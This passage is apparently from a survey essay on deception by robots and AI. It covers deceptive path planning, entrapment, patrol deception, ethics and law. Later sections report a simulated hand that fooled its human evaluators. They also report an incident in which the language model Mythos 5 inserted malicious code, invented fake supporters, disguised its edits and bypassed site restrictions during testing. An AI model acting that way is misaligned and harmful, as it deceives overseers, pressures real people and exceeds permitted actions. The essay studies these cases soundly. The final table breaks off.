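In the tests, each agent behaved deceptively until the observer placed its obstacle, then took the shortest remaining path. Each map had a period when a small change in the agent's position could change the observer's choice, and that choice had a large effect on the agent's costs. Suttle and colleagues call this period the critical deception window. It lasted from step 1 to step 5 on one map and from step 19 to step 30 on the other.

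During the window, the new methods generally produced shorter journeys than the older ones, although the older ambiguity method did better on the second map after step 26. The new methods also did at least as well as a cautious planner that prepares for the worst obstacle and does not try to influence the observer. Outside the window the results were mixed, and the older methods did better on the first map. It is hard to tell from two small maps how common such windows are or how long they usually last.

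This observer acts on its beliefs but still forms them naively. Suttle and colleagues accept this because it lets a computer solve the problem quickly. The cautious planner doesn't depend on the observer being naive, but the computation it needs roughly doubles with each additional place where an obstacle might appear.

### Trapping someone without arousing suspicion

The deceiver can also be whoever controls the surroundings. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (Cates, Kulkarni and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a thief in a showroom with automatic doors. Whenever the thief enters a room, a hidden program chooses which door to open and tries to steer them into a trap room. The thief has a map but believes the doors open at random. The intended application is computer security, where defenders already use decoy systems called honeypots to lure intruders.

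The program can't predict exactly what the thief will do, so it models the thief as usually, but not always, making good choices. It then plans for all the possibilities, as in other Markov decision processes. If it can't reach a trap, it tries to leave the thief in the least profitable position.

The program must also avoid being noticed. If the thief stays in one room and the same door keeps opening, they may become suspicious. Cates and colleagues therefore limit the program to a fixed number of steps. To set the limit, they imagine a thief who at first considers two explanations equally likely. Either the building works as expected, or the thief doesn't understand it at all and any move could lead anywhere. The limit is the length of the shortest sequence of events that would make the second explanation more likely.

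But this test can miss the suspicion it is meant to prevent. Suppose each room has three doors and the building has 30 possible positions. The first explanation gives each door a 1 in 3 chance of opening, while the second gives the thief a 1 in 30 chance of ending up in any particular position. Every opening therefore favours the first explanation by 10 to 1, even if the same door opens 20 times in a row.

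A real thief would probably consider a third explanation, that someone is controlling the doors. In a random building, a door that has opened once has a (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243, chance of opening the next five times too. After seeing this happen, a thief who had initially given a 1% chance that a controller was holding that door open would raise it to about 71%.

Cates and colleagues tested the program on standard planning problems, with traps at random locations and a limit of 15 steps. The table shows the average value an attacker could expect with and without the hidden defender.

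| Problem | Without defender | With defender |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4 × 4 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Grid, 9 × 9 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Four rooms, 9 × 9 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Collecting rocks, 6 × 6 | 868.91 | 0 |
| Avoiding puddles, smallest steps | 529.08 | 0 |

A value of 0 with the defender means the defender could always lead the attacker into a trap, which was easiest where there were few obstacles. The attacker in these problems slipped half the time, so the defender had more chances to disguise its interference as bad luck than it would in a more predictable environment. The tests used the planners' model of the attacker rather than people, so they don't show whether a person would have become suspicious.

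### How an observer can guard against deception

An observer who can't tell where an agent is going can still avoid false confidence. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) point out that existing goal-recognition systems give odd results when an agent behaves inefficiently. They propose a measure of how rational the agent appears and a formula that lowers the observer's confidence as that measure falls.

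The effect is similar to shrinking the exponents in their earlier formula. In the example where goal A was 95% likely, dividing the exponents by ten would lower that to 57%. The observer still thinks A is the most likely goal but is much less likely to commit everything to it.

This adjustment would help against the decoy visit, but only after the convoy has passed the decoy. Until then, the convoy is taking the best possible route to the decoy, so its behavior looks rational. Afterward, its route so far is inefficient for every goal, and an observer who notices this should become less sure that the decoy is the goal. The observer would still be uncertain of the real goal, so the deception would change from showing the false to hiding the real.

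Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) modelled other weaknesses of human observers in *Extended Goal Recognition* by adding attention and memory to goal recognition. They found that false beliefs can arise and persist even when nothing is hidden. In a companion paper, Masters, Smith and Kirley drew on stage magic, since magicians have long experience of predicting what an audience will infer.

Under the cost-difference formula, a lapse of attention could change which goal an observer thinks an agent is pursuing. Suppose two goals, A and B, are each 10 steps from the start. An agent moves to a place 6 steps from A and 9 from B, then to a place 7 steps from each. An observer who remembers the start sees equal progress towards both goals and gives each a probability of 50%. An observer who began watching at the intermediate place sees the agent move one step away from A and two steps closer to B,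 and would be 95% sure that the goal is B.

Masters and colleagues intended their model to help a deceiver predict when a person will be mistaken. The same predictions could help a defender decide when a second person or a recording is needed.

People also reveal their intentions through their gaze. *Goal Recognition for Deceptive Human Agents Through Planning and Gaze* (Le et al., 2021) combined people's eye movements with their actions, using data from 30 people playing a navigation game and 40 playing the board game Ticket to Ride. One of its models, which allows for deceptive gaze, gave promising results compared with the best earlier method. The model would not help against Dragan's disc, which has no eyes, and a designer could make a robot with eyes look anywhere.

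### Making a patrol look larger

Talmor and Agmon (2017), in *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, asked how long robots patrolling a closed perimeter could deceive an intruder who watches indefinitely. The robots try to look more numerous than they are. The intruder sees only one stretch of the perimeter, so the robots can bunch together there and spread out elsewhere.

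Robots that all circle in one direction at the same constant speed can't pass for a larger team forever. Suppose 10 robots patrol a perimeter of 100 segments, moving one segment per time step, and the intruder can see 20 segments. Without deception, the robots would be 10 segments apart. To pass for 20 robots, they have to be 5 segments apart in the visible stretch, which takes 4 robots and leaves 6 for the other 80 segments. A new robot must come into view every 5 time steps, so 16 must appear in the 80 steps that a departing robot needs to return. Only 6 are available, so the intruder will soon notice a gap.

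Faster robots can close the gap by hurrying through the hidden stretch. If *v* is their top speed as a multiple of the normal one, *k* robots can pass for at most

*k*′ = *k* × *Nv* / (*F* + *Wv*)

where *N* is the length of the perimeter, *W* the visible part and *F* the hidden part. At double speed, the 10 robots can pass for 16. To pass for 20, they need to go about 2.7 times as fast.

Robots that can't speed up can deceive the intruder by patrolling at random. They all turn round together at unpredictable moments, so one that leaves the visible stretch may soon come back. A few robots stay just out of sight on either side, copying the visible ones' movements and ready to join them. When the hidden robots get too far out of position, the program picks a series of moves that returns the visible ones to where they were, which gives the hidden ones time to catch up. It draws these moves at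 random, then changes as few of them as possible.

This method can make the robots appear at most 2*N* / (*F* + 2*W*) times as numerous as they are, which is always less than double. The 10 robots in the example can again appear to be at most 16.

Talmor and Agmon conclude that the deception can continue indefinitely, but their proof only covers an intruder who checks the spacing of the robots and the average proportion of turns. A more careful intruder might notice that the patrol never keeps going in the same direction for a very long time, as a truly random patrol occasionally would, or that the visible robots return to the same positions suspiciously often.

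Talmor and Agmon's other method uses scarecrows, cheap robots that look real but can't detect anything. Suppose 5 real robots circle the same perimeter, 20 segments apart, and breaking in takes 10 time steps. An intruder who starts just behind a robot will be inside before the next one arrives. If 15 scarecrows fill the gaps, the robots are only 5 segments apart and every place looks equally well guarded. An intruder who tries anyway has to pick a place at random, and about half the time a real robot will pass before the intruder gets inside.

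Scarecrows can't make the patrol as strong as it looks. In a random patrol, the real chance of detection is the apparent chance multiplied by the proportion of robots that are real. If half the robots are scarecrows and the intruder thinks the chance of detection is 60%, the real chance is 30%.

Deception with scarecrows, or fake robots, doesn't depend entirely on the intruder being unaware of them. Talmor and Agmon note that in a random patrol, an intruder who knew about the scarecrows would still choose the same place to break in. Knowing that some robots are fake would make the intruder bolder, but it wouldn't reveal which ones to avoid.

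## Should robots be built to deceive?

Time magazine listed Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot among the 50 best inventions of 2010, while a writer for New York Magazine called the experiment "foolhardy". In *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin quotes the criticism and suggests that people's reactions may depend on where they imagine robots using deception. He writes that most people accept it in war, but that elsewhere the dangers are "potentially real".

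### The case for

The running example in Wagner and Arkin's paper is a valuable robot on a military base that attackers are about to overrun. If the attackers find the robot, they gain information as well as hardware. The convoy planner similarly uses deception to protect a passenger, and the squirrel robot uses it to protect a store of supplies. Arkin cites Machiavelli, who thought deceit detestable except in war, and a US Army field manual on battlefield deception. On this view, a robot that lays a false trail does what soldiers have always done.

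A second argument is that deceptive planning can protect privacy. People who can't avoid being tracked can still choose a route that doesn't reveal where they are going. A route that merely keeps several destinations plausible need not convey anything false, which makes this the easiest kind of deceptive planning to defend. However, smugglers could use the same planner to hide their destinations.

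The third argument is that deception can help the person who is misled. Wagner and Arkin's example is a rescue robot that calms a panicking victim, and Arkin adds the care of people with dementia. *Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) describes Isaac and Bridewell's broader argument that a robot may deceive when its hidden purpose serves a greater good. On this view, most people would admire someone who lied to the Nazis about Jews hiding in the basement, so they should want a robot to tell the same lie.

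Arkin contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the utilitarian view that some lies do more good than harm. He then suggests that the rescue robot's intention is good even by duty-based standards. Kant would not have accepted this, since he thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding. A strict Kantian would reject the rescue robot's lie but might allow the ambiguous route.

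### Deceiving people for their own good

In *A Taxonomy of Robot Deception and its Benefits in HRI* (2013), Shim and Arkin sort robot deception into eight types, based on whether the target is a person or something else, such as an animal or another robot; whether the robot or the target benefits; and whether the means are physical, such as camouflage, or behavioural. The hiding robot, for example, deceives another robot for its own benefit through its behaviour.

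The taxonomy has no category for third parties, although robots usually deceive on someone else's behalf. When the hiding robot escapes, the army that owns it benefits. Shim and Arkin classify a robot sheepdog as deceiving sheep for the sheep's benefit, but the farmer has at least as much to gain. Danaher recommends always asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which a man courts a woman through someone else.

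Shim and Arkin argue that social robots should deceive people only for those people's benefit. In *Robot Deception*, Shim describes a program that uses criminology's categories of method, motive and opportunity. To find a method, the program starts with a truthful gesture and either omits it or replaces it with a false one. For example, instead of truthfully holding up three fingers, a robot could keep its hand down or hold up two. The program chooses between truthful and deceptive gestures using a record of which actions helped people in earlier situations.

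Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, tested the idea on the 34 people mentioned earlier, aged 58 to 95. They sorted pills into weekly boxes while a recording read out letters and, at ten random moments, asked for the third-to-last one. A small humanoid robot reacted to each answer with a happy or disappointed gesture. It was always honest with half the participants, but with the other half it began reacting happily to wrong answers once a person had made more than two mistakes. Everyone also did the task with a screen that turned green or red instead of the robot.

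The deceived group averaged 5.3 correct answers out of ten and the honest group 6.6, but the difference was not significant. The deceived group reported less frustration (*p* = 0.044), less time pressure (*p* = 0.009) and less effort (*p* = 0.006). Shim and Arkin compared six ratings, and the result for frustration would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

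Shim and Arkin suggest that the false praise motivated people to engage more with the task. But the question about effort asked how hard people had worked, so a lower rating could equally mean that those who thought they were doing well tried less hard. That would be a drawback in rehabilitation, where effort is often the goal. They also cite a therapy system that instead understates how much force patients are exerting, so that they push harder.

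The participants were undecided about the ethics. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they gave an average of 3.24 to the statement that a robot can misrepresent information if this helps people, and 3.0 to the statement that it should always be honest. They were slightly more accepting of deception when the question named a specific situation.

The evidence for a rescue robot that deceives victims to calm them is more indirect. Shim and Arkin point out that human rescuers sometimes hide how badly someone is injured. This shows that rescuers find this deception useful, but not that a victim would believe a robot, or that an honest robot with a calm manner would do worse.

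### Who paid, and what the researchers asked for

The US Office of Naval Research funded Georgia Tech's work on the hiding robot, the squirrel robot and the bluffing birds, and Arkin says the intended use was military. Researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory later contributed to Fatemi and colleagues' learned route planner and to Suttle and colleagues' work on observers that can block the way. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, funded the study of older people.

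Wagner and Arkin raised the ethical questions themselves. They expected others to develop deceptive robots anyway and called their own work "a stake in the ground" that showed such robots were possible. They asked professional societies to discuss "proactively rather than reactively" what regulations or guidelines should constrain designers. Arkin later warned about the research spreading beyond the military domain.

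One could object that the researchers built the robot before asking for the discussion. In their defence, the robot could do very little, and it gave people something specific to discuss.

In a later editorial, *Ethics of Robotic Deception*, Arkin wrote that researchers still had "absolutely no guidelines", although an initiative of the engineering association IEEE had taken up the question. A guidance page on machines that display or respond to emotion, *When, if ever, and under which circumstances, is deception performed by affective systems acceptable?*, gives an external authority, such as a licensing body or a regulator, a role in approving deception by these machines.

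### The case against

People generally trust a robot less once they notice that it has deceived them, and Wagner and Arkin (2009) acknowledged that deceiving too often could have bad consequences for the robot. Deception can also make people trust honest robots less. Suppose 80% of trapped victims are in no serious danger. If rescue robots say "you'll be fine" only to those people, a victim who hears it can rely on it. If half the robots also say it to everyone else, it is true 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89% of the time. If all of them do, it is true 80% of the time, and a victim learns nothing from hearing it.

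The best reply is that a panicking person doesn't calculate like this, and the robot may need only a few minutes of cooperation. That may be true of the first victims, but it becomes less likely as the practice becomes widely known, so it is hard to have both public discussion and effective lies.

Another objection is that vulnerable people who can't see through a deception usually can't consent to it. Shim and Arkin describe a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home, where residents with Alzheimer's disease who set off for home can wait safely. It works because they don't realise that no bus will come. Defenders can answer that the alternative may be a locked door, and that someone in the early stages of dementia could agree to the deception in advance.

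That is a good answer for the bus stop, where the benefit is obvious. It is weaker when the deceiver decides what counts as a benefit. Shim and Arkin treated people's reports of less effort as a point in their robot's favour, but a physiotherapist might have considered less effort a drawback.

The hardest problem is limiting a general method to permitted targets. Wagner and Arkin's rule for when a robot should deceive uses only the two parties' outcomes, so it can't distinguish an enemy from a customer. Suppose a shop's robot advises a customer who is choosing between two products. The shop gains 10 if the customer buys the expensive one and nothing if they buy the cheap one, while the customer's outcomes are the reverse. The robot's outcome depends entirely on the customer (α = 1) and their interests are opposed (β = −1), as in hide-and-seek, so the conditions for deception are met. Yet,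 as noted earlier, the rule can return "no" to deception for the rescue robot.

Wagner and Arkin could fairly reply that their rule identifies when deception is useful, and that they left others to decide when it is permissible. A designer could add a list of permitted targets, but anyone who copied the program could delete the list.

A stronger defence is that the methods add little to what dishonest people can already do. Salespeople have long known how to mislead customers, and anyone can lay a false trail. Publishing the methods also helps people who want to resist deception, which Wagner and Arkin list as a research topic. This defence is convincing for a robot that knocks over markers, but less so for programs that adjust to each observer, such as Cao and colleagues' route planner, because a person can't easily tailor a deception to each of thousands of people at once.

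### What the robot is deceiving people about

Danaher divides robotic deception into three kinds according to what the deception is about. External state deception is about the world outside the robot. In superficial state deception, the robot suggests that it has a capacity or internal state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or internal state that it has. The table applies these categories to some of the engineered systems.

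| System | What it misleads about | Kind of deception |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding robot | Where it went | External |
| Squirrel robot | Where the supplies are | External |
| Convoy with an ambiguous route | Its goal | Hidden |
| Robot arm that exaggerates | Its goal | Hidden and superficial |
| Scarecrow patrol robots | Their ability to detect intruders | Superficial |
| Robot that gives false praise | Whether an answer was right, and whether the robot is pleased | External and superficial |

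The hiding robot is a borderline case because its trail also conceals what it plans to do. The exaggerating arm appears under two kinds because it displays a false goal while concealing its real one.

Danaher thinks external state deception raises no special problem, because the rules that apply to people should apply to robots too. He argues that superficial state deception usually isn't deception, because we can judge other people's feelings only by how they behave. If a robot consistently behaves like a friend, he thinks we have as much reason to treat its friendship as real as we would a person's.

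Many people would reject this argument, including the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who holds that "simulated feeling is never feeling". But even if Danaher is right, his argument doesn't excuse the scarecrows. He accepts that a signal is deceptive if it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour, and a scarecrow's signal does so when the scarecrow fails to react to someone walking past.

Danaher worries most about hidden state deception. In his example, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera keeps recording. If the robot is a companion or carer, he calls this betrayal, because its friendly behaviour has encouraged the person to expect loyalty. He borrows the idea from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts "thick" relations, such as friendship, with "thin" ones, such as buying and selling.

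The convoy also hides an internal state, its goal, but it has no friendship with the enemy controller to betray. The seriousness of hidden state deception therefore depends on the relationship between the deceiver and the deceived. A care robot that used the convoy's program to disguise why it was entering someone's bedroom would be much worse than the convoy.

One weakness in Danaher's argument is that it requires people to have thick relations with robots, which Margalit suggests only humans can have. For sceptics, Danaher suggests that the law could instead extend to robots' makers the duties of loyalty it already imposes on professionals such as lawyers and trustees. He notes that these duties currently cover few of the situations in which people deal with robots.

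Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, take a stricter view of robots that seem human. They distinguish four levels:

- **Level 0:** the robot makes no claim to be humanlike.
- **Level 1:** it has humanlike features but makes clear that it is a machine.
- **Level 2:** it speaks as if it had aims of its own and doesn't correct people who believe this.
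- **Level 3:** it claims to have feelings, desires or a lasting self.

They recommend Level 1 for most purposes and would allow Level 3 only in rare life-or-death cases, such as telling a suicidal person "I will miss you if you die".

The levels measure only what a robot claims about itself. The hiding robot is at Level 0, although its whole purpose is to deceive. A rescue robot that says it is worried about a victim is at Level 3. One that tells a severely injured victim "I'm only a machine, but your injuries are minor" can be at Level 1, although its lie could do more harm.

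Babel and colleagues also require informed consent at every level, through a conversation about the robot's aims, methods and risks. A patient starting chemotherapy could have that conversation before a robot urges them to take their medicine, but someone trapped under rubble can't. The condition therefore rules out deceiving the trapped person, even if the lie might save their life.

### The false trail under the law of war

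The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law explains that the law of armed conflict permits ruses of war that break none of its other rules, but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which Case Matrix Network quotes, defines perfidy as leading an adversary to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, "with intent to betray that confidence". Pretending to be a civilian is one example. According to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the rule does not cover deception that only damages property.

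The hiding robot's false trail is a ruse because it misleads soldiers about where the robot is without suggesting that anyone has legal protection. It would be perfidy if the robot carried a red cross so that soldiers let it pass, and then attacked them. A trail that drew an attack onto a building full of civilians might break other rules, even though it isn't perfidy.

Wagner and Arkin's program can comply with the law fairly easily because it chooses from a fixed list of false signals, which a lawyer could check. A route planner is harder to check because it treats a hospital as just another possible decoy, and a detour towards one could lead the enemy to mistake an armed convoy for a medical one. Someone would have to mark such places as forbidden before running the planner.

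### The rescue robot under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't apply to an army's false trail, but it could apply to a civilian rescue robot. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists harmful manipulation and deception among nine prohibited practices, and this ban has applied since February 2025.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) describe the ban as covering "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with significantly harmful effects. The technique must also materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly for that reason.

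Suppose the robot tells a victim that a broken leg is only a sprain, so that they will hold still while rescuers free them. This is deceptive, and it changes the victim's behaviour by withholding information they need for an informed decision. But if the lie helps them get out safely, it causes no significant harm, so the ban probably doesn't apply. It could apply if the victim believed the robot, refused to go to hospital and lost the leg.

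According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a separate prohibition covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as those related to age or disability. This would matter more for a robot in a nursing home, but it too applies only when the exploitation is harmful. A robot that lied to residents to keep them from wandering into traffic would probably be lawful, while one that lied to sell them things they couldn't afford might not be.

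Babel and colleagues consider Level 3 robots legally questionable under the Act, partly because it requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). These rules would do little to protect the victim from a lie about the leg, because a robot can say that it is a machine and then claim that the leg is only sprained.

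## How does designed deception differ from deception that emerges from reward?

If a rescue robot is designed to lie about a broken leg, a regulator can ask its designer why. Other machines have misled people or each other without being designed to. The closest comparison with the engineered robots comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers breed control programs by selection. The researchers decide what to reward in every generation, so they know they never rewarded deception itself.

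### Robots that evolved misleading lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues simulated colonies of ten small robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source near one corner and a poison source near the opposite one. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each one, which was grey for food and black for poison. A robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for every twentieth of a second at the poison. It could also switch on a ring of blue light that the other robots could see. The light had no preset meaning, and using it carried no penalty.

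A neural network with ten inputs and three outputs controlled each robot. Two outputs drove the tracks and the third switched the light. The network had 30 connections, and a separate 8-bit gene set the strength of each, so a robot's genome was 240 bits long. The genes were random at first. After each generation, the researchers selected a fifth of the robots and recombined and mutated their genes to build the next generation. They ran 100 colonies for 500 generations, and repeated this 20 times in each of four conditions.

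Across conditions, the robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the researchers selected either the best individuals or every robot from the best colonies. These choices determined whether selection rewarded robots for helping their neighbours. Only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away, so a robot that drew others to the food risked losing its place.

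In three of the conditions, robots with working lights collected more points than robots whose lights the researchers had disabled. In one of these, the robots were identical and selection acted on colonies, and 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near the food and approach blue light. The other eight evolved to light up near the poison, and seven of those also avoided blue light.

Unrelated robots selected as individuals did significantly worse with lights than without them. In all 20 populations, they tended to light up when far from the food, yet in 17 they were still drawn to blue light.

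Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots' deception evolved in two stages. Early robots flashed at random, but as they got better at finding food, they gathered around it. This made the food the bluest part of the arena, so approaching blue light helped robots find it. A robot could then reduce the crowd around its food by shining its light elsewhere. The first stage has good support, because robots that the researchers forced to flash at random also evolved to approach the light. The second is more of an inference, though it fits the finding that attraction to blue light declined over the last 200 generations.

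The robots' losses are surprising because in Hespanha and colleagues' game, deception can't leave a rational attacker worse off than having no information. The evolved robots were worse off because selection had not yet removed their attraction to a light that had become a poor guide to food. Every robot was also both a deceiver and a target. Shining a light away from the food helps a robot compete with its neighbours, but when they all do it, the colony as a whole loses.

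### Going dark near the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, examined this condition more closely. They again used 100 groups of ten unrelated robots, individual selection, 500 generations and 20 repetitions, with slightly larger controllers of 33 genes. They also measured how much information the blue light provided about the food, on a scale from 0, where the light's direction was unrelated to the food's, to 1, where the light's direction was completely predictable from the food's.

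When the researchers let the genes control the light, this measure rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, as robots crowded round the food while still flashing at random. It then fell steeply until about generation 46. The robots lit up less often everywhere, but the drop was largest near the food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food.

A robot that lights up away from the food to draw others there is showing the false, while one that goes dark at the food is hiding the real. Both would be recorded as lighting up mostly far from the food, since that is where the second robot's remaining flashes would occur. The 2007 result could therefore come from either behaviour. The later experiment points towards concealment, because lighting up became rarer even away from the food, where a robot luring its rivals would need to light up.

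The robots never hid the food completely, and they remained slightly attracted to blue light to the end. Mitri and colleagues explain that selection against lighting up at the food weakened over time. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up there lost less by doing so. Eventually random mutations restored the behavior as fast as selection removed it. The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. The correlation between the robots' attraction to blue light and the strength of selection averaged only 0.13, and it was significant in 11 of the 20 repetitions.

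Crowding near the food probably helped keep the light informative. Mitri and colleagues put the concentration of robots near the food at 0.83 and the frequency of lighting up there at 0.12. If the first figure is the share of the group, about 8.3 of the 10 robots in each group were near the food, and about one of them had its light on at a typical moment. Even if the other 1.7 robots lit up half the time, they would add only 0.85 lights, scattered across the rest of the arena. So the food could still be the brightest place even though most of the robots there had their lights off.

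The populations also never settled on one strategy. The typical robot concealed the food, but in the last ten generations 11.2% of robots still lit up more than half the time at the food, and 32.6% avoided blue light. An engineered deceiver, by contrast, usually has one policy that its designer can read.

### A hand that only appeared to grasp

Selection by people can have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a training method developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. The system uses many such choices to build a reward function, a formula that predicts what the person would prefer. The program then learns by trial and error to score highly on it. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

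One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators rewarded it because this looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Dragan and colleagues' robot arm also misled people by how it moved, but its program explicitly minimised the probability that a viewer would guess the right bottle. The simulated hand had no such objective. It was trained with a method for teaching robots what people want, and its trick worked because people could not see whether it had done what they wanted. OpenAI gives one example and no figures, so readers cannot tell how often training produced such tricks.

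### A language model that invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, documented a much more elaborate case while testing whether language-model agents could break into a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access on and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project in July 2026 and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

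UK AISI says that nobody had instructed the model to deceive, and calls the deception a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible by permitted means, but the model also took forbidden actions when it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Not all nine involved deception.

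### Four questions

The table compares these three systems with four engineered ones. The trained path planner is Fatemi and colleagues' agent, which receives a bonus when an observer assigns a higher probability to a decoy than to the true goal.

| System | Is misleading someone an explicit aim in the program? | Who supplied the deceptive acts? | Is there a model of the mark? | What would have to be removed to stop it? |
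|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding robot | Yes | The designers, as a list of false signals | Yes, a network of probabilities | The deception rule or the list |
| Squirrel robot | Yes, as a fixed rule | The designers | Only assumptions built into the rule | The false patrol |
| Convoy route planner | Yes | A search, following the designers' criteria | Yes, a formula | The deceptive criteria |
| Trained path planner | Yes, in the reward | Training | Yes, in the reward | The bonus, followed by retraining |
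| Evolved robots | No | Mutation and selection | No | The competition that rewards it, or the lights |
| Simulated hand | No | Training | Partly, a learned prediction of evaluators' choices | The evaluators' blind spot, or the reward for appearances |
| Mythos 5 | No | The model | Probably, but nobody wrote one | No known component |

Only the engineered systems have an explicit aim of misleading someone. Even the squirrel robot, which does not represent what a competitor believes, has a state that exists only to mislead competitors. The evolved robots' 30 connection strengths include nothing comparable. Their selection rule awarded points for time at the food, and someone reading it would have to run the experiment to discover that robots would hide the food.

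The same systems differ in how someone could stop the deception. The squirrel robot would go on visiting its stores if someone removed its false patrol, and the route planner would be an ordinary route-finder without its deceptive criteria. Stopping the trained path planner's deception takes more work, because deleting the bonus from the code would not change an agent that had already learned from it. But its designers know what to delete and can train a new agent without it.

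Stopping emergent deception usually means changing a condition that made it advantageous. The other three conditions in Floreano and colleagues' experiment are good evidence of this. The arena, lights and controllers were the same, but signalling became useful to the colony when the robots were related or when selection acted on colonies. For the simulated hand, the researchers changed what the evaluators could see. That stopped one trick, but the hand's reward still depended on how its behaviour looked to the evaluators, so training could produce another wherever they had another blind spot.

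Mythos 5 is harder to correct because its reward and training data are vast and nobody has identified which part led to the fake accounts. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation, starting just before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the model's own summary of its work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, the model still went ahead in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 samples.

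The explicit instruction therefore worked most of the time, but people can only forbid behaviour they foresee. UK AISI responded by restricting internet access and monitoring tests as they run, which limits what a deceptive model can do without making it less deceptive.

Having a model of the target doesn't distinguish designed deception from emergent deception. The squirrel robot was designed to deceive and the evolved robots were not, yet neither kind has an explicit model. The designed hiding robot does have one, while the simulated hand learned from a formula that predicted its evaluators' preferences. The researchers built that formula so that the hand would do what people wanted, but it worked equally well for finding what would fool them. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers before it invented identities to persuade them, which suggests it had some representation of how they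 would react, though no programmer specified one.

Designers of deceptive systems vary in how much of the deception they specify. The designers of the hiding robot and the squirrel robot listed the deceptive acts themselves. The route planner's designers defined what counts as deceptive and used a search to find the route. Fatemi and colleagues went further and had their agent learn through training how to find such a route. Their agent may therefore mislead in ways they did not expect, as an evolved robot would, but they intended it to mislead.

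### How capable does a deceiver have to be?

By 2010, Wagner and Arkin's toy-sized robot had deceived another robot by knocking over a few markers. This suggests that deception needs very little intelligence, and that no AI system is too simple to deceive others. The evolved robots strengthen the argument, since nobody gave them a false signal to send and their inherited programs took up 30 bytes.

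The objection is that engineered machines provide little evidence about when a system would start deceiving on its own, because their designers supplied both the motive and the occasion, as Wagner and Arkin did for the hiding robot. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted deception that nobody had designed. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI whose goals conflicted with those of its makers would behave cooperatively while it was weak, because it would understand that they would otherwise stop it. Experiments with a robot programmed to mislead do not test whether another system would reason this way.

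The objection is right about Bostrom's prediction, but it doesn't entirely rule out the low threshold. His scenario combines three features that can occur separately: the system deceives its own overseer, nobody asked for the deception, and the system deceives because it foresees how the overseer would react to the truth.

The hiding robot predicts its seeker's reaction, but its designers built it to deceive, and the seeker isn't its overseer. The simulated hand misled the people overseeing its training although nobody had asked it to, and it was far less capable than the system Bostrom imagined. However, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the hand foresaw their reaction, and trial and error would have produced the same trick without foresight. So a system needs little capability to mislead an overseer, though it may need a great deal more to plan the deception.

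Mythos 5 comes closer to planning. It seems to have invented supporters because it expected a maintainer to be wary of its code. But the maintainer had no part in the test, and the evidence doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive UK AISI. The model routed traffic through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, but UK AISI says it did so to get round restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The Tor traffic was also the first thing to alert the security team.

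It is also unclear what the model believed. It often stated, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often concluded from this that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as "motivated reasoning" that favoured whatever let the model finish the task. In the replays with enough added evidence, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but in separate samples it attacked anyway. A system hiding its plans from its overseers would be unlikely to give such a damaging answer.

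Järviniemi and colleagues also gathered some direct evidence on capability by running eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. This measures attacks rather than deception, although faking an identity was one of the stages leading up to the attack.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
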